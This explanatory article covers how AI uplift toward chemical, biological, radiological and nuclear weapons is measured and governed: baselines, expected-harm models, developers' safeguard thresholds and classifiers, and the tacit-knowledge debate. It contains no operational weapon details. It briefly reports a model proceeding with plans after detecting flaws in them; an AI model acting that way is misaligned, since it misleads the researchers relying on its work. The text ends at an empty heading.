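# How AI uplift for weapons is assessed and governed as dual-use information

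## What weapons uplift and dual-use information are

In the study of AI and weapons, uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available resources. The subject arose because general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain scientific papers, plan experiments and help work out why they failed. This help is useful in medicine and industry, but a weapons programme could use it too. In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). The larger developers have since written capability thresholds into their safety policies. These are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

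### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they would have under a baseline condition, usually internet access without AI. A model can score well in a biology examination and still give no uplift, if a search engine would have led the same person to the same answers. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define CBRN uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence misuse, beyond what public tools alone would allow. They count only weapons meant to cause at least 100 casualties. They measure the help a model gives someone drafting a plan from nothing ("generative" uplift) separately from the help it gives someone improving an existing plan ("revisionist" uplift).

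Other organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Readers therefore need to know the person, the task and the baseline to interpret a headline that a model "gives uplift".

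The baseline is the hardest of these to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that some web pages are written by AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get unintended help from AI. Participants can also use a chatbot at home. For this reason, some developers base the comparison on an earlier year. Anthropic has used online resources at the level of 2023, and OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk refers to the tools available in 2021.

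The baseline date determines what an uplift figure measures. Uplift measured against a 2021 baseline includes everything AI has added since then, while uplift measured against what people can already use today, including other companies' models, includes only what one more release would add. That addition may be close to nothing even when the total since 2021 is large.

### Dual-use information

Dual-use information is knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, so its content does not reveal the user's purpose. For example, drug chemists need to know which molecules would poison a patient so that they can drop them early, and a generative model for drug discovery therefore works with a prediction of toxicity that its users try to keep low. Researchers once set such a model to seek high toxicity instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that within six hours it had produced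 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of them deadlier than known chemical weapons. The output was a list of candidates, which brought no one closer to having the chemicals themselves. But no developer could have removed the dangerous knowledge from that model and kept the useful part, because the same knowledge of toxicity served both purposes.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that, in research generally, a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also identify a therapy, and one that improves chemical synthesis may support both medicines and toxic substances. The World Health Organization's guidance for the life sciences, which the survey of life scientists *Unmet Expectations* follows, treats dual-use information risk as separate from laboratory accidents and the deliberate misuse of a laboratory's material. This risk comes from publishing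 or sharing research that makes it easier for others to do harm, and it can arise without anything physical leaving the laboratory. It is one kind of information hazard, which is any risk that arises from spreading true information.

### What stands between information and a weapon

Someone who has the information still has to plan, get materials, acquire practical skill, produce the agent or device, and deliver it. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, divides these steps at the point where planning turns into physical work.

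*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides developing and using a biological weapon into six stages and identifies the barriers at each. Lack of information is the main barrier only at the first stage, choosing an agent and planning. People trying to get materials face physical obstacles and suppliers' checks. Altering an agent and preparing it for use require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and struggle to pass on in words. Delivery has physical and operational barriers, and institutional barriers such as disease surveillance make it harder to avoid detection.

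Since every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, each conditional on success at the earlier stages. In an invented example, an untrained person has a 50% chance of success at planning, 20% for materials, 1% for practical skill, 10% for production and 10% for delivery, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 100,000. A model that made planning certain would double this to 2 in 100,000, the most that better planning advice could achieve. A model that raised the figure for practical skill from 1% to 3% would triple the original chance to 3 in 100,000.

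Even the doubling may not happen. The later percentages describe people who completed the planning by themselves. Someone who completed it only because a model helped may well be worse at lab work than those people, which would lower their chance of success at the next stage. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of the same kind of chain, finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on actors.

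There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, an actor can obtain materials or deliver a weapon by several routes and needs only one to succeed, so Anterola and colleagues warn that a single small number for either stage understates the risk. Second, the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* judges that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening, and laboratory automation could replace some manual skills with instructions supplied by software.

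The type of uplift also depends on the kind of AI. Language models mostly lower informational barriers, whereas biological AI tools, which learn from biological data such as sequences or structures to predict or design molecules, can help design the biological agent itself. With both, the concern has been that AI would help people follow known routes to a weapon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claim, at its time of writing, that AI models had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon.

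### Why biology dominates the debate

*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats AI-enabled biological weapons as a different class of threat because an infectious agent copies itself and can spread around the world, whereas a bomb or a toxic cloud harms the people near it. Biology also has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a rare material that hardly anyone needs and that governments can guard. As Chan and colleagues note, the materials and technology for weapons work overlap with those of ordinary research. Knowledge and skill therefore make up more of the barrier to building a biological weapon. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so anyone can download, run and alter them.

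Nuclear weapons are at the other end, because a better explanation removes little of the difficulty. Much of the basic physics has been public for decades, and the fissile material is scarce, guarded and very expensive to make. The nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues gave their participants had no production stage and ran from acquiring what was needed to transporting it and crossing a border.

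Radiological weapons spread radiation or contamination without a nuclear explosion, so they avoid the hardest engineering. In the same tests, which compared written attack plans before a model's release, this was the only one of the four domains with confirmed material uplift. Material uplift means a difference that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The result covers only plans on paper, but it is a reason not to assume that the biological findings apply to other weapons.

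Information about which chemicals are toxic is comparatively easy to find, as the drug-discovery case suggests. But chemical weapons do not reproduce, so harm grows with the quantity made and dispersed, and controls on precursor chemicals become a greater obstacle as that quantity grows.

Conventional weapons such as explosives and armed drones do less harm per attack, but people attempt such attacks far more often. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They note that human skill, not AI knowledge, has passed between conflict zones so far. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use his case to challenge the idea that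 the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from biological weapons as well as many assume.

### Whose uplift

The same answer from a model helps some people more than others. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) sorts possible attackers by the people, facilities and money they have, and Chan and colleagues describe what AI is likely to add for each type. The table combines these and omits one intermediate type of group.

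| Actor | People and budget (Righetti) | What AI mainly adds (Chan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | One to five people with at most an undergraduate degree and a basic home set-up; $10,000 to $1 million | Information and troubleshooting, with expertise and physical work still the limit |
| Trained scientists | One to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with access to a university facility; $10,000 to $1 million | Speed, breadth and troubleshooting, and a bridge into neighbouring fields |
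| Organised groups | Up to tens of relevant doctorates and a moderately sophisticated facility; $1 million to $100 million | Information that pooled skills and equipment can turn into operations |
| States and equivalents | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities; $100 million to $10 billion | A small relative gain on top of strong existing abilities |

The boundaries between types of actor are not sharp. By the estimates Righetti collects, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, compared with $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. "Untrained" also covers a range of skill levels. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also single out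 insiders, who already work in a laboratory or company and can get around its checks.

Developers' thresholds do not cover all of these people. Anterola and colleagues find that the lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe novices or actors with low to medium resources who want to make known weapons. The upper thresholds, where they exist, concern expert teams and novel agents. Neither level covers state weapons programmes.

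### Added expected harm

To compare these actors one needs a common unit, and the usual one is expected harm. In its simplest form:

Added expected harm = number who try × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI) × harm per success

Test results are often given as a ratio. Anterola and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic set a doubling of scores in advance as a signal for its trials with experts. A ratio can mislead about risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 untrained people try to make a weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 3 in 100,000. The chance has tripled, and the expected number of extra successes is 1,000 × 2/100,000, or 0.02. Suppose 10 skilled actors also try, and the model raises each one's chance from 1% to 2%. Their chance has only doubled, but the expected number of extra successes is 10 × 1/100, or 0.1,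 which is five times as many. The untrained group would need 5,000 people to match that, and more if the skilled actors' weapons would do greater harm.

The simple formula assumes that AI changes neither the number of people who try nor the harm per success, though it might change either. If the model also encouraged another 1,000 untrained people to make an attempt, the expected number of successes would be 2,000 × 3/100,000 with AI and 1,000 × 1/100,000 without it, a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.02. Anterola and colleagues use a fuller version that compares the product of all the factors with and without AI. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, but are less sure that it will make attacks more severe.

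Published models disagree about whether powerful or weak actors pose more of the risk, and the answer depends on the numbers used. In the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, the likely perpetrator of a biological event is a powerful actor, although weak actors are far more numerous. If fewer steps are needed to cause the event, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

Righetti's estimate gives more weight to people with less training. It covers individuals, or groups of up to five, who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It assumes a future AI that enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. The yearly probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any countermeasures.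 Much of the increase comes from the large number of graduates. Ten percentage points of about 20 million graduates is two million people, whereas a rise from 20% to 40% among 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates is 30,000.

The uncertainty is very large. Righetti's 90% range for the higher death toll runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the median among eleven outside reviewers was 8,000. Anterola and colleagues explain that better data will not soon narrow this uncertainty, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in the modern era that nobody has observed the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Such a model therefore can't be checked against outcomes. The formula is most useful for showing which assumption causes a disagreement.

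### Three positions

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to limit, because they use different estimates in it. Some argue that a single successful attack could do so much harm that developers should withhold capabilities as a precaution, before anyone has shown that they lead to attacks. In August 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported that Anthropic had taken this approach with its most capable model, keeping protein design and other research biology out of general access on the ground that without strong safety measures such abilities "could enable bad actors to perform dangerous research".

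Others would focus controls on skills and materials rather than information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still pose significant challenges for novices. If they are right, better explanations from a model barely raise a novice's chance of success, and limits should apply to DNA suppliers and access to laboratories.

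The remaining position is to give access according to who is asking. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, describes managed access, in which developers control who can use a tool and how. It adds that without well-defined threats, it remains unclear which tools merit managed access, who should manage it and who should have access. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report that Owens describes, favours tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive biological data. The RAND report pairs limits on information with limits on materials, so the positions can be combined in practice.

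They disagree partly about facts. They dispute whether help with knowledge carries over into work at the bench, and whether it does so more for beginners or for people who already have a laboratory. They also dispute whether a safeguard can distinguish a dangerous request from ordinary research when the content is the same, and whether limits on one company's model achieve anything if a comparable model is free to download. Their other disagreements are matters of judgement about how much delay to medical research to accept for a small and unmeasurable reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and who should decide.

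## The case for restricting models before harm is shown

People who favour precaution object to waiting for an AI model to lead to a biological attack before restricting models, though they do not claim that one already has. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. An epidemic cannot be undone, whereas a developer that blocks too much can lift the excess restrictions a few weeks later, with some work lost in the meantime.

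The loss from a biological attack could also be very large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 did about $16 trillion of harm to health and the economy in the United States alone. Anthropic concludes that even a modest rise in the chance of a biological attack deserves high priority, because defences are hard to build and there may be no early warning.

Advocates of precaution hold that a developer who cannot rule out that a model would give serious help with a weapon should act as if it would. This had little effect on earlier models, because developers could show that they were too weak to give such help. Recent models match or beat experts on many written tests, so developers can no longer rule out danger that way, but high scores do not prove that a model would help someone through months of practical work. Anthropic says it cannot settle the question because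 it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and its tests use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had already written this burden of proof into its safety policy. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needs stronger safeguards unless the company has established that the model is far enough below the capability threshold. The threshold here was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use CBRN weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before, without having determined whether the model needed them.

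According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold but improving, and after its launch Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for the next model. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

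Anthropic also ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It later reported that participants using Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The score with Opus 4 was about 2.5 times as high, below the company's threshold of 2.8 times. But Anthropic gave a spread of 13 points either way on the 63%, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold. The trial therefore could not rule out that the model exceeded the threshold, although every participant still made critical errors.

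Anthropic responded with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without safeguards. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and they targeted help with long sequences of steps rather than single facts that anyone can look up. The company said it might return to the earlier safeguards if further testing showed that they were enough. It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, under those earlier safeguards because it could still rule out the need for ASL-3 for that model. Anthropic therefore still used test results to decide which models to restrict, even though the tests could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous.

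### OpenAI's "High" classification

Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. A model counts as "High" under OpenAI's safety policy if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but would treat it as High anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

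The tests had shown a modest advance. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, judged the agent about as capable as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

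OpenAI's argument was more about the series of models than about this one. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it believed that several small increases could together push a model past it. This addresses a real weakness in comparing each release only with the last, since a long run of small increases would never trigger safeguards. However, it shows only that some model in the series will cross the threshold, not that this one had. The experts' findings also concerned trained users more than the novices the threshold describes.

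OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. It later classified GPT-5's reasoning model in the same way, again without definitive evidence, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, endorsed the approach in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

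### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic extended its limits on weapons-related requests to cover most of biology. It released one new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model, like earlier ones, as able to help people with basic training make known weapons (the company's CB-1 threshold). It judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to make novel weapons (CB-2), but called this judgement much less clear than before.

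The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. All the teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought truly new, and it went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, and it could not rule out that the model could already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

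At the launch, Anthropic said it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related queries was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained the choice. Harmful work in biology can look like ordinary research, and a precise classifier takes time to build. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists would have gone without the model's full abilities during that delay anyway, so the broad restriction left them almost no worse off than waiting would have, and everyone else gained. But biologists did lose a great deal relative to a release under the older, narrower classifiers.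 Delay is the right comparison only for someone who already accepts that those classifiers were not enough.

### A rule for deciding

The precautionary argument can be written as a rule. Restrict when:

r × p × L > C

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe that the unrestricted model would make possible, and L is the loss if it happens. The variable r is the share of that risk that the restriction removes, and C is the loss the restriction itself causes, including delayed research.

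Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A restriction that halves this risk prevents 0.5 × 1/10,000 × $10 trillion, or $500 million, of expected loss a year. If the restriction costs $200 million a year, it is worth having. The table shows how the result changes when one figure falls and the others stay the same.

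| Invented case | p per year | r | r × p × L | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $500 million | $200 million | Restrict |
| Catastrophe less likely | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | $50 million | $200 million | Do not restrict |
| Restriction less effective | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $100 million | $200 million | Do not restrict |

The decision changes if p falls below 1 in 25,000 or r falls below 20%. Nobody knows either figure that precisely. A 2.5-fold drop in p is enough to reverse the decision, while Righetti's range for yearly deaths spans a factor of about 250.

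Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026) reported that some of the actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Only one misuse case of any kind in the report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. These cases show that some people do try, but disrupted attempts give little idea of how often an attempt would end in catastrophe.

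The value of r depends partly on whether a safeguard is switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run for eleven months on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and thought other unknown gaps were more likely than before.

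One developer's restriction removes little risk if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, though the same restriction could remove a great deal if every developer adopted it. Anthropic therefore assesses both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does.

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (June 2025) quoted an OpenAI representative as saying that safeguards needed "near perfection". The rule is less demanding, since in the example a restriction that stops only half the risk is still worth imposing. But the rule doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, a developer might have to withhold the model altogether.

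### Whether the argument justifies too much

If L is large enough, the rule supports almost any restriction. With r at 50% and C at $200 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of harm justifies a restriction if someone values the loss at more than $400 quadrillion, and a person who counts human extinction and all future generations can easily reach that figure. The same arithmetic could support closing university microbiology courses, which also teach skills that an attacker could use. C can also include a catastrophe, for example if a restriction delays a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic.

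A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten limits later as well as loosen them, which also weakens the argument for restricting early because limits can be loosened later. Anthropic, for example, suspended all access to Fable 5 and later restored it. But it cannot take back information that users have already obtained, or stop an attack that has already begun. The difference between restricting too much and restricting too little is greatest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them.

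Developers who restrict early reply that they confine their restrictions to the worst outcomes and review them as evidence arrives. The first claim is convincing for ASL-3. Its classifiers covered a narrow class of weapons-related help, and vetted users could get exemptions. Both kept C low, so the restrictions can pass the rule without an enormous value for L.

Fable 5's launch restrictions were much broader. They diverted everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic acknowledged the frustration but said that misuse could be catastrophic. That argument can justify almost any restriction, so the case for one this broad depended on its being temporary.

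In August 2026 Anthropic released an update that, in its own testing, cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The reduction came from a better classifier, and the company had not found that the danger was smaller. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted.

The review of ASL-3 has been less complete. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still reported significant uncertainty about the model's risk. It applied ASL-3 to later models if they were at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserved its more expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. Since the later models were stronger, keeping the safeguards may well have been right. Anthropic did run new trials with human participants on Mythos 5, mostly to test whether the model could help people develop novel weapons. But a limit that a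 company adopts until better evidence arrives will become permanent if nobody collects that evidence.

Developers can also change the standard during review. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. It still restricted Fable 5's biology capabilities, and it kept the same safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, while again judging the underlying model to be below CB-2.

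In practice, these limits have depended more on Anthropic's judgement than on its threshold. The reply would be stronger if developers said in advance which results would lift a limit and let outsiders check those results. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the CB-2 decision based on public evidence, pointed out that Anthropic relies on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

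## The case that skills and materials, not information, are the barrier

Scholars who study past biological weapons programmes tend to think that better information hardly changes anyone's chance of making a weapon. In their accounts, the programmes struggled with laboratory skill, production and management, and rarely with a lack of written knowledge. If they are right, the precautionary rule leads to a different conclusion, because a model that explains biology well would do little to help anyone make a weapon, and restricting it would mostly hold back medicine and research.

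Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have expected one new technique after another, from DNA synthesis to the gene-editing method CRISPR, to let untrained people make biological weapons. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that a US commission predicted in 2008 that there would be an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, but this is only weak evidence for the sceptics, since few people may have tried.

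### Tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, distinguishes several forms of tacit knowledge, which go beyond laboratory tricks that nobody has written down yet. Scientists can put some of it into words, but often only while working beside a colleague who needs it. Some is unconscious, so a person may not realise that the exact way they perform a step is what makes an experiment succeed. A team can also hold knowledge that no single member has, and this tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

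Written instructions that work in one laboratory may also need changes in another, because water, equipment and reagents differ between sites. The Soviet Union had this problem when it sent protocols and samples for its anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site then took another three years, for a total of five. The factory had started with extensive documents and the agent itself, which is more than a chatbot could supply.

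*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on the subject and describes a civilian team that spent ten years preparing an influenza experiment and four years carrying it out. The team published the work in eight pages. Some officials feared that terrorists could repeat the experiment by reading the article, but the article did not contain the skill the team had accumulated.

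Kathleen Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, argued in a 2013 book that threat analysts work within a "technological frame", concentrating on techniques and equipment and neglecting the social conditions in which people make them work. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces part of the mistake to nuclear weapons, where access to material is a real barrier. Because biological equipment is sold openly, analysts wrongly inferred that biological weapons must be easy to make.

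### Programmes that had money and staff

The 2014 book compares five programmes, run by the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The American programme ran for almost three decades and built up research, production and testing, but never produced a biological weapon that suited the armed forces. The Soviet programme had more money and people but still fell short of its aims.

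*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a programme's success depends on how its leaders organise and manage the work, and that hiding a programme restricts the flow of knowledge inside it. Iraq and South Africa chose people for loyalty over scientific credentials, and fear drove many of their decisions. A small terrorist group would also need to hide its work.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant case for AI because it was not a state. It had tens of millions of dollars and members with scientific training, but its biological programme still failed. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the cult's management resembled the Soviet model, but the cult lacked the long scientific tradition that had helped the Soviets. It also lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin and used it to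 attack the Tokyo subway in 1995, so the failure of its biological programme is evidence only about biological weapons.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Aum Shinrikyo cult, came to suspect that American talk of how easy biological weapons were to make was a trick to waste terrorists' efforts. Al-Qaeda's then deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his organisation considered such weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them". Sceptics take this as a reason not to exaggerate what AI makes possible, because public alarm may encourage attempts.

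Five cases are a small basis for a general rule, however, and only one of them involved a terrorist group. All five programmes also ended before most people had access to the internet or chatbots. Researchers can study only exposed programmes. Many of the causes of failure were management problems that a better-run group might avoid.

Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, largely agrees with the book and calls the lone terrorist with a basement weapon a Hollywood fantasy. But he objects that the book never defines success. He notes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. A programme that fails to meet an army's requirements for precision and reliability can still be capable of killing a great many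 civilians. Hymans also points out that South Africa's programme supplied weapons for assassinations, which was mainly what its leaders wanted.

### How much skill an attacker needs

SecureBio challenged the skills argument more directly in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire but deny that every attacker needs it. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty, which makes several barriers look like one large one.

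| Skill | Time to learn (Jia and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to new equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

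These figures show that basic laboratory work is an ordinary skill. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, since most of these people were taught in working laboratories. In the table, learning to adapt a protocol takes months to years, which fits what happened at Stepnogorsk. SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore disagree less about how long the hard skills take to learn than about whether an attacker needs them.

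How much skills and materials limit an attacker depends on the attack. The Soviet military wanted very large quantities of a reliable product, whereas an attacker using an agent that spreads from person to person would not need to produce that much. Estimates of how many people could already carry out an attack vary for the same reason. Some estimate that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, while SecureBio counts hundreds of thousands who routinely do laboratory work.

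A model might also pass on some of the skill itself. In 2014, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of tacit knowledge. A model acting as a tutor could answer the same question twenty times and ask what the learner saw when an experiment failed. The Soviet designers presumably taught their colleagues at Stepnogorsk partly through this kind of conversation, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make one form of tacit knowledge explicit by talking as they work.

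She replies that beginners cannot tell when the tutor is wrong, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone manual skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera likewise holds that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory that no text contains.

The first half of this reply has become weaker. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined a 2025 trial in which AI gave beginners no significant overall advantage, and found that wrong advice from the models explained part of the result. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The second half still holds, though people can learn some manual skills from a screen. Participants in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). The control group also had YouTube, so what people learned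 from it does not count as uplift from AI.

### Marginal risk

Sceptics also argue that much of the information a model gives is already public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) builds on this point with a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing technology such as web search. The method was written for open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any model.

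Under their method, an analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst next establishes how much risk exists without the model and which defences already limit it, and only then judges the evidence that the model adds risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

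Existing defences can greatly reduce the risk a model adds. In an invented example, suppose a model would cause 0.02 extra successful attacks a year if nobody checked orders for materials. If checks stop nine attempts in ten, the figure falls to 0.002. This holds only if the model does not also help people get round the checks, so an analyst has to examine the defences rather than assume they work.

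Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The 2023 study they chose for biology identified a threat but did not establish the existing risk or show that open-weight models added to it. They said that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that risk has increased.

Public information can still be hard to use, because someone may need to find it in dozens of papers, recognise which parts matter and put them together. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and searching, probably without success, for the pieces. This is a good objection to the claim that a model adds nothing because its facts are online. Measuring marginal risk accounts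 for the objection, since a trial that gives one group a model and another a search engine captures this difference.

Developers still run too few such comparisons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model could do later, since users can alter it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known kinds of risk and does not weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits.

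Much of the dispute between sceptics and the precautionary camp is about what to do when nobody has made the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic treated the missing evidence as a reason for restrictions, while sceptics conclude that nobody has justified the restrictions.

### The evidence in December 2024 and since

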